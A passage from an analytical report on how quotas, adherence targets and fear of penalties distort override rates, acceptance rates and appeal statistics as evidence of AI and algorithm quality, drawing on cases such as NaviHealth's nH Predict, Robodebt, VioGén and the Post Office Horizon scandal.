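The two kinds of target push the acceptance rate in opposite directions. Suppose a developer sees 1,000 suggestions a month, of which 600 are unsuitable. She rejects 90% of the unsuitable ones and 10% of the good ones, so she accepts 60 unsuitable and 360 good suggestions, an acceptance rate of 42%. If her employer then sets a token quota and she requests another 500 suggestions she never intends to use, her acceptance rate falls to 28%, although the assistant is as good as before.

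Suppose her employer instead appraises developers by the share of their code that AI writes. Writing her own code then counts against her even when the suggestion was bad, so the policy works like an adherence target, though it may look like a usage mandate. She starts to accept half of the unsuitable suggestions and 95% of the good ones, which raises her acceptance rate to 68% although the assistant is still the same.

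If she later deletes or rewrites all the unsuitable code, the share of suggestions that survive is a better measure. In this example, that share hardly changes, from 36% before the code-share target to 38% after it. As with the re-entered drug orders in Seoul, the log records an acceptance even though the person rejected the recommendation.

Survival is a weaker measure if the employer calculates AI's share from the finished code, because developers then have a reason to leave poor suggestions in place or let the assistant write 50 lines where 10 would do. Colleagues may have to deal with the result. Osmonbekov reports that Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, who had earlier called embracing AI "a baseline expectation", complained in September 2026 about AI-generated code and emails that create more work for the colleagues who review them.

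Even without targets, acceptance rates are hard to compare between assistants. A vendor can raise the rate by making its assistant offer suggestions only when the next line is obvious. Developers would accept a larger share of them, but each would save less work.

### The case for quotas

Employers who set quotas can argue that people need a push to change how they work. Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that people are rigid in how they do things and that most won't try something new without an incentive, although he also criticised Amazon's reported leaderboard. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result, but one exceptional engineer's experience is weak evidence about everyone else.

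The medical-device company provides better evidence, since the share of employees who had ever tried the assistant quadrupled in three months. But the quota began in every branch at once, so Gong and colleagues had no comparison group and do not claim to have measured the quota's effect. The assistant had been available for only a month, so some people would presumably have tried it later anyway. The share also includes people who tried the assistant only once, so it does not measure how many made it part of their work.

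The benefits may also be temporary. Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford University told the Washington Post that mandates may raise productivity in the short term, but that employees later tend to feel devalued and find ways to do just enough to comply. DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, says leaderboards can encourage people to experiment with AI but thinks the drawbacks largely outweigh the benefits. Ankit Jain, a founder quoted by LeadDev, thinks companies went wrong when they judged performance by token counts, a measure meant for introducing people to AI, and not when they adopted the measure.

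A temporary quota could help an overseer judge quality. Before the mandate, 85% of the company's employees had never used the assistant, so their lack of interest was almost no evidence of how good it was. Once they have tried it, whether they continue is better evidence, if the employer then lets them choose. A lower quota does not necessarily deter new users, since first-time use rose briefly when branches switched to the lower quota of 100. But the company never removed the quota during the study, so nobody knows how many of the people who started because of it would have kept using the assistant by choice.

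## Cases in which staff were discouraged from overriding

The medical-device company counted its employees' queries and left them free to ignore the answers. NaviHealth, an American company that manages care for health insurers, judged its staff partly against a target for how closely patients' stays in nursing homes matched an algorithm's predictions.

### NaviHealth's 1% target

NaviHealth works for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. It reviews whether they should keep paying for a patient's rehabilitation after a hospital stay. Its algorithm, nH Predict, predicts how long the patient will stay in a nursing home by comparing her diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of patients in a database of six million. UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the largest Medicare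 Advantage insurer, bought NaviHealth in 2020. It renamed the company Home & Community Care in 2024, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, a report by the trade publication Becker's.

A case manager, typically a nurse or therapist, collects the patient's records, runs the algorithm and either supports a longer stay or recommends ending payment. A physician decides on any denial. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents that set targets for case managers. They had to keep patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's projected length in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. Former employees said that anyone who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

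Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals. She had missed paperwork deadlines as well as the length-of-stay target, so the target may not have been the only reason. UnitedHealth denies that it gives staff incentives to use the tool to deny care, and says it considers many factors when it reviews their work. A NaviHealth spokesperson said that when staff missed a target, supervisors looked into the possible reasons, and that missing it did not affect the care of individual patients.

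The target applied to the total days for all of a case manager's patients. If the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their actual stays could total up to 101 days. The 2023 total included "short stays", in which patients soon went back to hospital or chose to recover at home. The table shows possible results for ten patients with a predicted stay of ten days each.

| What the patients do | Total days | Target met? |
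|---|---|---|
| All ten leave on day 10 | 100 | Yes |
| Five leave on day 5 and five on day 15 | 100 | Yes |
| Nine leave on day 10 and one on day 12 | 102 | No |
| One returns to hospital on day 2, four leave on day 12 and five on day 10 | 100 | Yes |

In the second row, the algorithm is off by five days for every patient, but the case manager meets the target. In the last row, one patient's relapse allows her to extend four other stays.

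Short stays also make it hard to tell how much stricter the 1% target was, because the 2022 document did not mention them. Suppose NaviHealth left them out that year, and one of the ten patients returns to hospital on day 3. Under the 3% target, the other nine could stay a combined 2.7 days longer than predicted. Under the 1% target with short stays included, they could stay a combined eight days longer.

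Case managers would often miss a target this narrow by chance, even with a very good algorithm. One case manager whom Ross and Herman interviewed had 27 patients. Suppose the algorithm predicts 17 days for each of them and is right on average, but individual needs vary with a standard deviation of eight days. If every patient stayed exactly as long as they needed, the total would exceed the target about 46% of the time, or about 36% of the time for 300 patients over a year. A case manager who met the target every month would therefore probably be cutting some stays short or be unusually lucky.

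The case managers covered by one internal presentation met the target early in 2023 and exceeded it by the summer. The algorithm may have become less accurate, the patients may have been sicker, or more of them may have appealed, which typically added several days to a stay. The totals do not show which of these explains the change.

An overseer can normally check a predicted length of stay against the day the patient is ready to leave. The target undermines this check, because a patient may leave on the predicted day only because payment stops. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, was predicted to stay 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on day 17. In a log of paid days, the prediction would have looked almost perfect. But medical notes showed that she still could not dress herself or push a walker unaided, and a federal judge later ruled that the insurer owed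 her for more than three further weeks of treatment. Her case dates from 2019, before UnitedHealth bought NaviHealth, so the targets in the documents did not cause it.

In another case, the algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days for Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg and had been ordered to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. She stayed for nearly three months, and a judge ruled that her insurer should pay in full. Both women had legal help and reached a judge, so their cases are weak evidence of how often the predictions are wrong. NaviHealth could not cite a peer-reviewed study of the algorithm's accuracy. Several former employees told Ross and Herman that the algorithm helped them understand patients' needs, and blamed the way managers applied it.

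If a predicted length of stay is right on average and patients' needs vary evenly around it, about half of patients will need to stay longer than predicted. Case managers can extend those stays only if they treat the prediction as a rough guide rather than a deadline.

### What UnitedHealth says, and the lawsuit

In a February 2026 court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*, UnitedHealth Group says that only physicians deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the nH Predict algorithm. According to the company, case managers can approve further care but cannot refuse it. They use the algorithm to help set dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs care, though they remain responsible for the schedule.

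Even if all of this is true, the target could still have shortened patients' stays. A case manager can approve more days without referring the case to a physician, but one who is worried about her target has a reason to refer it. The physician may then depend heavily on the case manager's notes. In 2021, staff complained that a physician kept overturning their recommendations for continued care, including for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told Ross and Herman that the company was unaware of the complaints and that it trained physicians to read every document.

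The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) in the case also alleges that NaviHealth disciplined staff who departed from the algorithm. It cites STAT for the 1% target, so it does not independently confirm that figure. Its claim that the algorithm has a 90% error rate is based on how often patients win appeals. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (KFF, 2026) reports a similar success rate for appeals of refused nursing-home admissions across all Medicare Advantage insurers, but patients appealed only 18% of those refusals.

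In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims in the lawsuit and left two based on the insurance contract. These depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the case may not settle how accurate the algorithm is. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) left open whether the company used nH Predict to decide coverage, but required it to hand over documents going back to November 2017 on the performance reviews, pay and discipline of case managers and physicians who make recommendations on this kind of care.

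Those documents could be more informative than the former employees' accounts, because they cover the period before the insurer began using the algorithm in July 2019. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that the insurer's refusals of post-hospital care more than doubled after it started using NaviHealth. But that figure is for admission requests, while the 1% target concerned the length of stays the insurer had already approved.

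The case was still a proposed class action in autumn 2026. In May, the magistrate judge, Shannon Elkins (2026), gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask the court to certify the class, and said the case should be ready for trial in December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). These dates may have changed, because on 1 September the court extended a deadline for expert evidence and told the parties to propose changes to the rest of the timetable (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

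### Polish clerks who could change the answers

The Polish profiling algorithm calculated a jobseeker's category from 24 pieces of information, some of which the clerk entered during an interview. Jobseekers in the third category were eligible for very little help. Clerks could change the category, but some managers discouraged or banned this.

According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that studied the system in 2015, clerks changed fewer than 1% of the categories. Among the likely reasons, it named a lack of time, a belief that the computer was objective, and fear of supervisors, which is the only one of the three that involves pressure from management.

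Some clerks also disagreed with the software without recording an override. Staff told researchers in interviews that clerks sometimes adjusted a jobseeker's answers, or the way they asked the questions, to get the category they thought right. The software then recorded that the clerk had accepted its recommendation. If clerks formally changed six categories in every 1,000 and influenced another 60 by adjusting the answers or questions, the override rate would be 0.6%, although they had disagreed in 6.6% of cases.

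Changing the answers damages the data more than a missing override does, because it also corrupts the record of the jobseeker's circumstances. An auditor who later compares the category with the answers will find that they match. But if the software kept earlier versions of the answers, the auditor could see that a clerk had changed one and immediately recalculated the category. An unusual number of scores just above or below the line between two categories would be another clue, like the cluster at exactly 200 queries at the medical-device company.

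Other evidence against the system came from Poland's Supreme Audit Office, which criticised it as ineffective and warned that it could lead to discrimination. The government abolished it in 2019. Neither criticism includes an error rate. One would be hard to define, because whether a jobseeker belonged in the third category depends partly on how much help the state thinks she should get.

### Robodebt, where most debts had no reviewer

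Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. From 2016, it took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. If they could not explain a difference, the system could calculate a debt.

Averaging gives the wrong fortnightly income for anyone with uneven earnings. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the second half. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so her correct claim looks like an overpayment.

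Compliance officers used to check such discrepancies themselves, for example by asking employers for payslips. The scheme moved most of that work to the people who received the letters. Staff who still handled cases described pressure to complete many reviews. A volume target discourages overrides, much as a requirement to justify them does, because accepting the calculation takes less time than gathering evidence against it.

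Robodebt has no agreement figure comparable with the others. Most debts had no reviewer who could have overridden them, so an override rate of zero would have reflected the scheme's design. Some staff disagreed with the scheme. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department in 2017 to warn that it was treating people unfairly, but override counts don't include warnings like hers.

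The evidence about quality is much stronger here than in the other cases. The government conceded in court in 2019 that it had no lawful basis for a debt calculated by averaging, and later refunded more than A$700 million. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. The refunds show that the absence of overrides did not mean the calculations were sound, but they do not give an exact error rate, because some people whose debts relied on averaging may have received too much.

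### Spanish police and a 95% agreement rate

VioGén, which Spain's interior ministry introduced in 2007, estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. A police officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level that guides how much protection the woman gets. An officer who thinks the level is too low can raise it, which commits the police to providing more protection.

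The pressure on the officers is less explicit than at NaviHealth. Raising a level uses scarce police time, and an officer who followed the software may find it easier to justify her decision if the woman later comes to harm. The officers agree with the software about 95% of the time.

Agreement could be high because the software is good. Officers supply its information themselves and may have largely formed a view by the time they finish the questionnaire, so a well-designed score should usually match that view. Agreement could also be high because officers are not judging the cases independently, as the EDPS warned. With a 5% override rate, the formula for the possible error rate is almost no help, because even if every override was appropriate, between 5% and 100% of the scores could have been wrong.

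The New York Times reported in 2024 that, in a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the women had a rating of negligible or low risk. This is a serious warning that women with low scores can still be in danger, but it does not show that the software ranks women badly. Suppose it rates 90,000 women as low risk and 10,000 as higher risk, and that one in 10,000 of the first group and five in 10,000 of the second are later killed. Nine of the 14 deaths would then be in the low-risk group, even though the risk in the other group is five times as high.

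The newspaper also reported that 8% of women with a negligible rating and 14% of those with a low rating later reported further harm. The rate should be higher in the low group, as it is here. To judge how well the software separates the groups, an overseer would also need the figures for women with higher ratings, and would have to allow for the protection those women received. All of these figures would omit women who are too frightened to go back to the police.

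Specialists could provide better evidence by reassessing a random sample of the cases in which officers agreed with the score. They would read the full file but not see the score. If their assessments matched nearly all the scores, the 95% agreement rate would mostly reflect quality. If they thought that many of the women needed more protection than the scores indicated, the officers had been missing errors or letting them stand.

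The ministry could also compare files that contain important facts the questionnaire does not ask about, such as a recent threat in an unusual form, with files that do not. Officers who exercise their own judgement should raise the level more often when the file contains such facts, just as the car-parts merchants' knowledge helped most with products the forecasting tool had little data on. If the override rate were 5% in both groups, that would suggest deference. Neither test would show whether officers defer out of fear or out of trust, so the ministry would have to ask them, preferably with their anonymity protected.

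### Nurses who need permission to disagree

Hospital alerts can also be hard to override when nurses need a doctor's approval. In 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported on Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, who received an alert that a patient might have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Beebe thought the alert was wrong because leukaemia can produce similar signs, but hospital rules required a blood test. She could override the alert with a doctor's approval, but said she would face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the blood, and the patient did not have sepsis.

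A log would record this as agreement, although Beebe disagreed and was right. In the threshold account, the need for approval made overriding take more effort, and the threat of discipline added a penalty. But a missed case of sepsis can kill within hours, while an unnecessary blood test usually does much less harm, so a hospital could reasonably want nurses to test a patient even when they think the alert is probably wrong.

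Staff who followed the sepsis alert learned something about its quality, because the test showed that it was a false alarm. Ending a patient's payment on the predicted day produces no such evidence, since nobody finds out what would have happened if payment had continued. An adherence target therefore makes quality harder for overseers to judge in cases like the second.

The newspaper also cited a survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United. About a quarter said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in their patients' best interest. Of these, 17% said they could override it, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union campaigns on the use of AI in hospitals, and nurses with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages probably do not represent nurses in general.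 Override rates are hard to compare between hospitals, since nurses with similar opinions of an algorithm may have very different permissions to override it.

### When following the AI becomes the default

Staff can feel pressure to agree with AI even without a written rule or target. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers at their workplaces for about 90 minutes each. They distinguished three roles for AI by who made the decision and who had to answer for it.

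The six doctors used AI as an assistant and made the final decision themselves. The five bank employees worked with software that approved or refused loans, and had to explain its decisions to customers. In the third group, which included fast-food crew members, a recruiting director and a supply-chain analyst, AI directed people's work or made recommendations they were expected to follow. That expectation could come from formal supervision, workplace norms or colleagues.

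When workers are expected to follow a recommendation, they have to defend a decision to depart from it. A recruiter who interviews someone from further down the ranked list might have to explain that choice if the interview goes badly, while one who interviews the top candidate would not. This need for justification isn't visible in the software, where an auditor would find that accepting and overriding the recommendation each take one click.

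Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for situations in which workers must answer for outcomes that the AI has partly or wholly decided. This asymmetry gives an overseer reason to find out who made each decision before calculating an override rate. The doctors' rate might reflect their judgement of the AI, but an employee who only passes on a loan decision has nothing to override. The study had only 16 participants, who volunteered after seeing flyers or messages on university mailing lists, so it can identify these arrangements but cannot be used to estimate how common they are.

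### What the case reports cannot measure

These cases show that some employers discourage overrides, and how they do it. Staff who disagreed with a system stopped asking for exceptions, changed the inputs, complained to someone else or followed an alert they thought was wrong. The cases don't show how common any of this is. Journalists and official inquiries look for harm, so companies that let staff disagree freely rarely make the news, and staff at a company where pressure worked without attracting attention may never talk to a journalist or an inquiry.

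The cases also do not show what the override rate would have been without the pressure. In Poland, the natural way to estimate this would be to compare offices where managers banned changes with offices where they did not. Suppose half the offices had a ban and recorded no overrides, while the others recorded a rate of 1.2%. The national rate would be 0.6%, and lifting every ban might only double it. The low rate would then be mainly due to other factors, perhaps the clerks' workloads or their trust in the computer. If the offices without a ban had recorded 15%, the bans would matter far more, but a national rate below 1% would then mean that nearly every office had a ban.

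## Complaints and appeals when people cannot leave

An employee who doesn't dare override a system may still complain about it, and so may the people affected by its decisions. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when a product or an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Staff under a usage mandate cannot stop using the system, and jobseekers with only one job centre cannot go elsewhere. Older Americans can leave a Medicare Advantage insurer for the public programme, but *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*, from the advocacy group the Medicare Rights Center, says that some who want to cannot afford it.

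Complaints can increase when people cannot leave. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries. He reasoned that the customers who cared most about quality, and would have complained loudest, had switched to lorries. When an employer makes an AI tool compulsory, sceptics who would otherwise have stopped using it may complain instead.

But preventing people from leaving can also discourage them from complaining. The threat of leaving gives a complaint much of its force, and a vendor risks little by ignoring users who have no choice. Users who expect to be ignored have less reason to complain.

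Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees dislike an optional AI tool. Of these, 150 stop using it, 20 complain and 30 put up with it. The company then makes the tool compulsory. If complaining is easy and managers act on what they hear, 100 of the 150 might complain, raising the total from 20 to 120. If managers treat complaints as resistance to AI, the total might drop to five. Complaints can rise or fall in this way even though the tool is the same and 200 people still dislike it.

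### Why people keep quiet

Complaining takes time and often achieves nothing. Suppose a fault wastes ten hours of an employee's time a year, and she thinks a complaint has a 5% chance of getting it fixed. On average, complaining will save her half an hour. If the form takes an hour to fill in, she won't bother, even though a fix would save each of her colleagues ten hours too.

*Organizational Silence* (2000), by the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, argues that whole workforces can fall silent. Managers who fear criticism, or who assume that they know best and that staff are out for themselves, tend to centralise decisions and give staff few ways to report problems. Employees compare experiences and come to share the belief that speaking up is pointless and dangerous. The paper is theoretical, so it cannot show how common this is. In later interviews with 40 employees,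 Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin found that most had at some point kept a concern from their boss.

Since employees learn from one another, a manager may deter many complaints by punishing just one. An overseer who ranks offices by how few complaints they produce could then put the office with the most frightened staff first. An anonymous form would help staff who fear punishment, but those who think nobody reads it would need to see that earlier complaints had changed something.

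### What successful appeals say about the other denials

Appeals seem to offer better evidence of quality than other complaints because someone has to rule on them. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* against UnitedHealth and NaviHealth, whose staff had a target for matching the algorithm's predictions, alleges that patients appeal only about 0.2% of denials and win more than 90% of those appeals.

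Neither figure is a measurement of NaviHealth's denials. The 0.2% comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance. The plaintiffs give the 90% "upon information and belief", which in law means they believe it but do not claim to know it first-hand.

If both figures were right, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180 of those appeals. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800 denials. The share of denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 0.18% (180 denials), if all the unreviewed ones were correct, to 99.98% (99,980 denials), if they were all wrong. The same calculation gave the possible error rates of prescribing alerts, with overrides in place of appeals. Here it assumes that appeals always reach the right answer, and it covers only denials, since patients don't appeal when an insurer pays for more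 care than they need.

To narrow the range, an overseer has to know who appeals. The table shows three shares of wrong denials that would each produce 200 appeals, 180 of them successful.

| Share of denials that are wrong | Wrong denials that patients appeal | Correct denials that patients appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The plaintiffs' claim that the algorithm has a 90% error rate corresponds to the last row, where a patient with a hopeless case is as likely to appeal as one with a strong case. That seems unlikely, because patients and their doctors usually have some idea of whether they will win. But the sickest patients may have the strongest cases and the least energy to appeal. If they appeal less often than others, the true error rate could exceed 90%.

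Patients can stop appealing because it seems futile, as one plaintiff's account shows. Glennette Kell was recovering from emergency leg surgery in a nursing home in September 2023 when UnitedHealth decided to stop paying, according to the lawsuit. She won an appeal to an independent reviewer, but a second denial letter had arrived the day before the decision. She lost a later appeal and paid about $10,000 herself. After another operation in November, her doctor again referred her to a nursing home, but she went home because she expected UnitedHealth to refuse. Her choice would have left no denial or appeal in the insurer's records. The lawsuit alleges that the company instructs staff to issue a new denial after every successful appeal.

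### The latest Medicare Advantage figures

Official data offer firmer numbers, mostly about prior authorisation, the insurer's approval of a treatment before it will pay. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, covers admissions to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024.

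| | Denials that patients appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Possible share of wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lawsuit's allegations | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% to 99.98% |
| All prior authorisation, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Nursing-facility admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |

Patients appeal far more often than the lawsuit alleges, but the ranges are still too wide to be much use. NaviHealth handled half of the requests for nursing-facility admission. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the NaviHealth denials that were appealed. Calculating a range for NaviHealth would also require its own appeal rate.

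In the newest data, from 2025, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the denials that patients appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The lower reversal rate may not mean that appeals have become less successful since 2024, because the earlier figures cover all insurers and include urgent requests. Insurers also don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so a reported reversal rate of 0% could mean either that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed.

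The success rate of appeals can be a misleading measure of how many denials are wrong. In 2019, patients appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2022) examined a sample of that year's denials, whether or not patients had appealed them, and found that 13% were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules. Treating the success rate as the share of wrong denials would have overstated that share about sixfold, while counting only successful appeals, about 6% of denials, would have understated it by more than half. The comparison is rough because the sample covered 15 insurers over a single week in June.

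### Why a reversal is not quite an error

An insurer may reverse a denial because it has received new information. A hospital might leave a therapist's notes out of the original request and send them only with the appeal, so the denial may have been reasonable on the evidence at the time. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, made this argument about the nursing-facility figures, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. KFF also names missing documents as a possible explanation. Its 2024 figures include partial reversals too, so if a patient asked for 14 therapy sessions, got 10 and won one more on appeal, that would count as a successful appeal.

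The appeal rules also matter. In Medicare Advantage, an independent body automatically reviews any denial that the insurer upholds on appeal. The Inspector General has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to consider appeals carefully. Insurers in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, face no such automatic review. They reversed 47% of appealed denials in 2025, compared with 67% in Medicare Advantage. Some of that gap may come from the automatic review rather than from worse first decisions in Medicare Advantage.

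An insurer might also concede because paying is cheaper than arguing. The lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth usually doesn't contest appeals that reach a judge. If so, a patient's victory at that stage is weak evidence that the denial was wrong, because nobody defended it. Conversely, a patient with a good case may lose because she can't explain it well.

A very high reversal rate still deserves an investigation. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing-facility denials, according to Becker's. Either the first review was poor or reviewers regularly decided without the necessary documents, and both are problems for patients. Those who appealed waited about six days for a decision, and 17% waited ten days or more, often in hospital. Missing paperwork is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it should affect other kinds of care too. Yet in the HHS Office of Inspector General's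 *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, insurers reversed only 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals.

The investigation should start with a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. If most of those denials were correct, patients were good at choosing when to appeal, but if most were wrong, many patients went without care that the insurer owed them.

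### Complaints about Horizon

The British Post Office received many complaints about its accounting software, Horizon, and dismissed them for years. Horizon was not an AI system, but sub-postmasters, who ran post office branches under contract, had to use it. It sometimes showed that money was missing when it was not. The Post Office then held sub-postmasters liable for the alleged shortfalls and prosecuted many of them.

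The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that complaints about Horizon, the Post Office's branch software, began almost as soon as it reached branches, from about September 1999, and grew louder over the years. Some employees of Fujitsu, the supplier, knew before the rollout that Horizon could produce false data. A number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known. Yet the Post Office maintained that the data were always accurate. The Inquiry estimates that courts convicted about 1,000 people on the basis of Horizon evidence.

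Many sub-postmasters have said that when they reported a problem, Post Office staff told them nobody else had one. Sub-postmasters who sued also alleged that the helpline misinformed callers about problems with the software, according to a case summary published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry. Telling callers that nobody else has the problem makes it harder to find the cause. Suppose 60 of 10,000 branches normally report an unexplained shortfall each month, and after a faulty update 300 do. The organisation can see a fivefold increase, but each sub-postmaster sees only her own shortfall. If she believes she is the only one, she will suspect her own arithmetic or her staff.

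The Post Office took 15 months to reply to Alan Bates, who later led the sub-postmasters' campaign, and then gave him 16 days to respond. It wrote that it had needed a consistent approach "for all such cases", which was a hint that he was not alone. According to a legal analysis of the letter, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, there must have been other cases.

Complaining was also risky, and some sub-postmasters who appeared to accept Horizon's figures did not. Those whom the Post Office suspended and later reinstated usually had to accept liability for the shortfall. The Inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, has little doubt that lawyers advised many defendants to plead guilty to false accounting, which carried a lower risk of immediate prison than theft. An overseer who used repayments and guilty pleas to check Horizon would have found many that wrongly appeared to confirm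 its figures. Horizon also showed gains that did not exist, and sub-postmasters presumably had less reason to complain about those.

Sub-postmasters could leave, but leaving was costly. Some resigned after repeatedly paying for shortfalls, and the Post Office could not necessarily tell from a resignation that the software was at fault. Complaints became effective once people combined them. Sub-postmasters founded a campaign group in 2009, and about 555 claimants took the Post Office to court, where the judge accepted their main arguments in 2019. About 10,000 people are now eligible for compensation, although the Inquiry accepts that some shortfalls came from mistakes in branches.

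The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, admitted in a statement that it "did not listen to postmasters" (Post Office, 2025). The remaining volumes of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report, which will set out the evidence about who knew of the faults, had not appeared by November 2026.

### Complaints about the quota, not the tool

Complaints led the Chinese medical-device company with the AI quota to halve it within months. Branches reported that staff found 200 queries a month time-consuming and difficult to complete, and headquarters lowered the target without reviewing usage figures, according to Gong and colleagues.

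Several things probably made this easier than complaining about Horizon. Branches passed on the feedback, so no individual employee had to stand out. Everyone had the same quota, so nobody could tell an employee that hers was an isolated case. And headquarters could easily halve the quota, whereas the Post Office would have had to question its prosecutions and the money it had collected.

However, the feedback concerned workload, not the quality of the assistant's answers. Employees may resent a quota of 200 questions and not mind one of five, whether the answers are excellent or poor. The complaints so gave headquarters good evidence about the quota but almost none about the assistant. Staff evidently also left out the padding, which they had good reason not to mention.

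Employees may even complain that a system undercounts their use of AI. Huxiu's *多少大厂牛马正在被强迫使用AI？* (2026), a Chinese magazine column about compulsory AI use at work, describes an internet company in Shenzhen where one department requires AI to write more than 80% of each programmer's code. Every day, programmers post screenshots in a chat group to ask why the counting software has classified their AI-written code as handwritten. An overseer would be wrong to count these messages as complaints about AI.

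Criticism of the AI itself may appear elsewhere. The column mentions an Alibaba employee who complained on social media that her department required AI-written analysis reports. She said the same data and instructions produced a different analysis each time, and that she could have done the work three times over in a spreadsheet. Such a post is more informative about quality than the programmers' screenshots, but a count of internal complaints wouldn't include it.

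### Corrections that staff withhold

The same column quotes an unnamed employee who deliberately leaves the AI's mistakes uncorrected, for fear of being fired once the AI has learned to do the job. This is one reported remark, with no indication of how many people do the same. But the column also describes an animator who lost her job in April 2026, not long after she had trained an AI assistant to draw her characters reliably, which is a reason to take the fear seriously.

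An employee who withholds corrections for this reason is afraid of improving the system, not of disagreeing with it. A credible promise about her job might reassure her, but a promise that nobody will suffer for an override would not. Her fear may also grow as the AI gets closer to replacing her, so she might correct a smaller share of its remaining mistakes. The falling number of corrections would then exaggerate the AI's improvement, and if the vendor trains the system on accepted answers, it would also learn from the mistakes she left uncorrected.

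## Planted errors as a test of reviewers

An overseer who wants to know how many mistakes staff let through can add planted cases, to which she already knows the right answers, to their normal work. A job centre might test its clerks like this:

1. Specialists choose old cases and agree on the right category for each.
2. The overseer attaches a wrong recommendation to some of the cases and the right one to the others.
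3. She changes the names and adds the cases to the clerks' queue a few at a time.
4. The software records whether the clerk overrides the recommendation, then stops the decision from taking effect.
5. The overseer leaves the planted cases out of the office's ordinary override rate and the clerks' appraisals.

The test needs both wrong and right recommendations. The wrong ones measure the clerks' catch rate (c), and the right ones measure their needless-override rate (w). Without the right ones, a reviewer who rejected everything would seem to have perfect detection, as Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*.

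Clerks can't tell which cases are planted, so they handle them under the same caseload, with the same forms and the same fear of penalties, as the rest. A clerk who notices a planted error but is too afraid to change it counts as having missed it. The overseer needs it counted this way because the clerk would let a similar real error through too.

### From the catch rate to the error rate

Planted cases supply the values of c and w that the overseer needs to turn the override rate (r) into an error rate (e) with the Rogan–Gladen formula:

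e = (r − w) / (c − w)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978. It can help interpret the fall in the job centre's override rate from 13.25% to 7.75% after a software update. Either the error rate had dropped from 15% to 5%, or the clerks had stopped catching most of the errors.

Suppose the overseer plants 60 errors. Clerks as vigilant as before would catch about 36 of them, but these clerks catch 14, or 23.3%. If they still needlessly override 5% of correct recommendations, the error rate is:

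e = (7.75% − 5%) / (23.3% − 5%) = 15%

The update has brought no improvement. Sixty errors is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 14% to 35%. If r and w are taken as known, the error rate is between about 9% and 29%, a wide range but still well above 5%.

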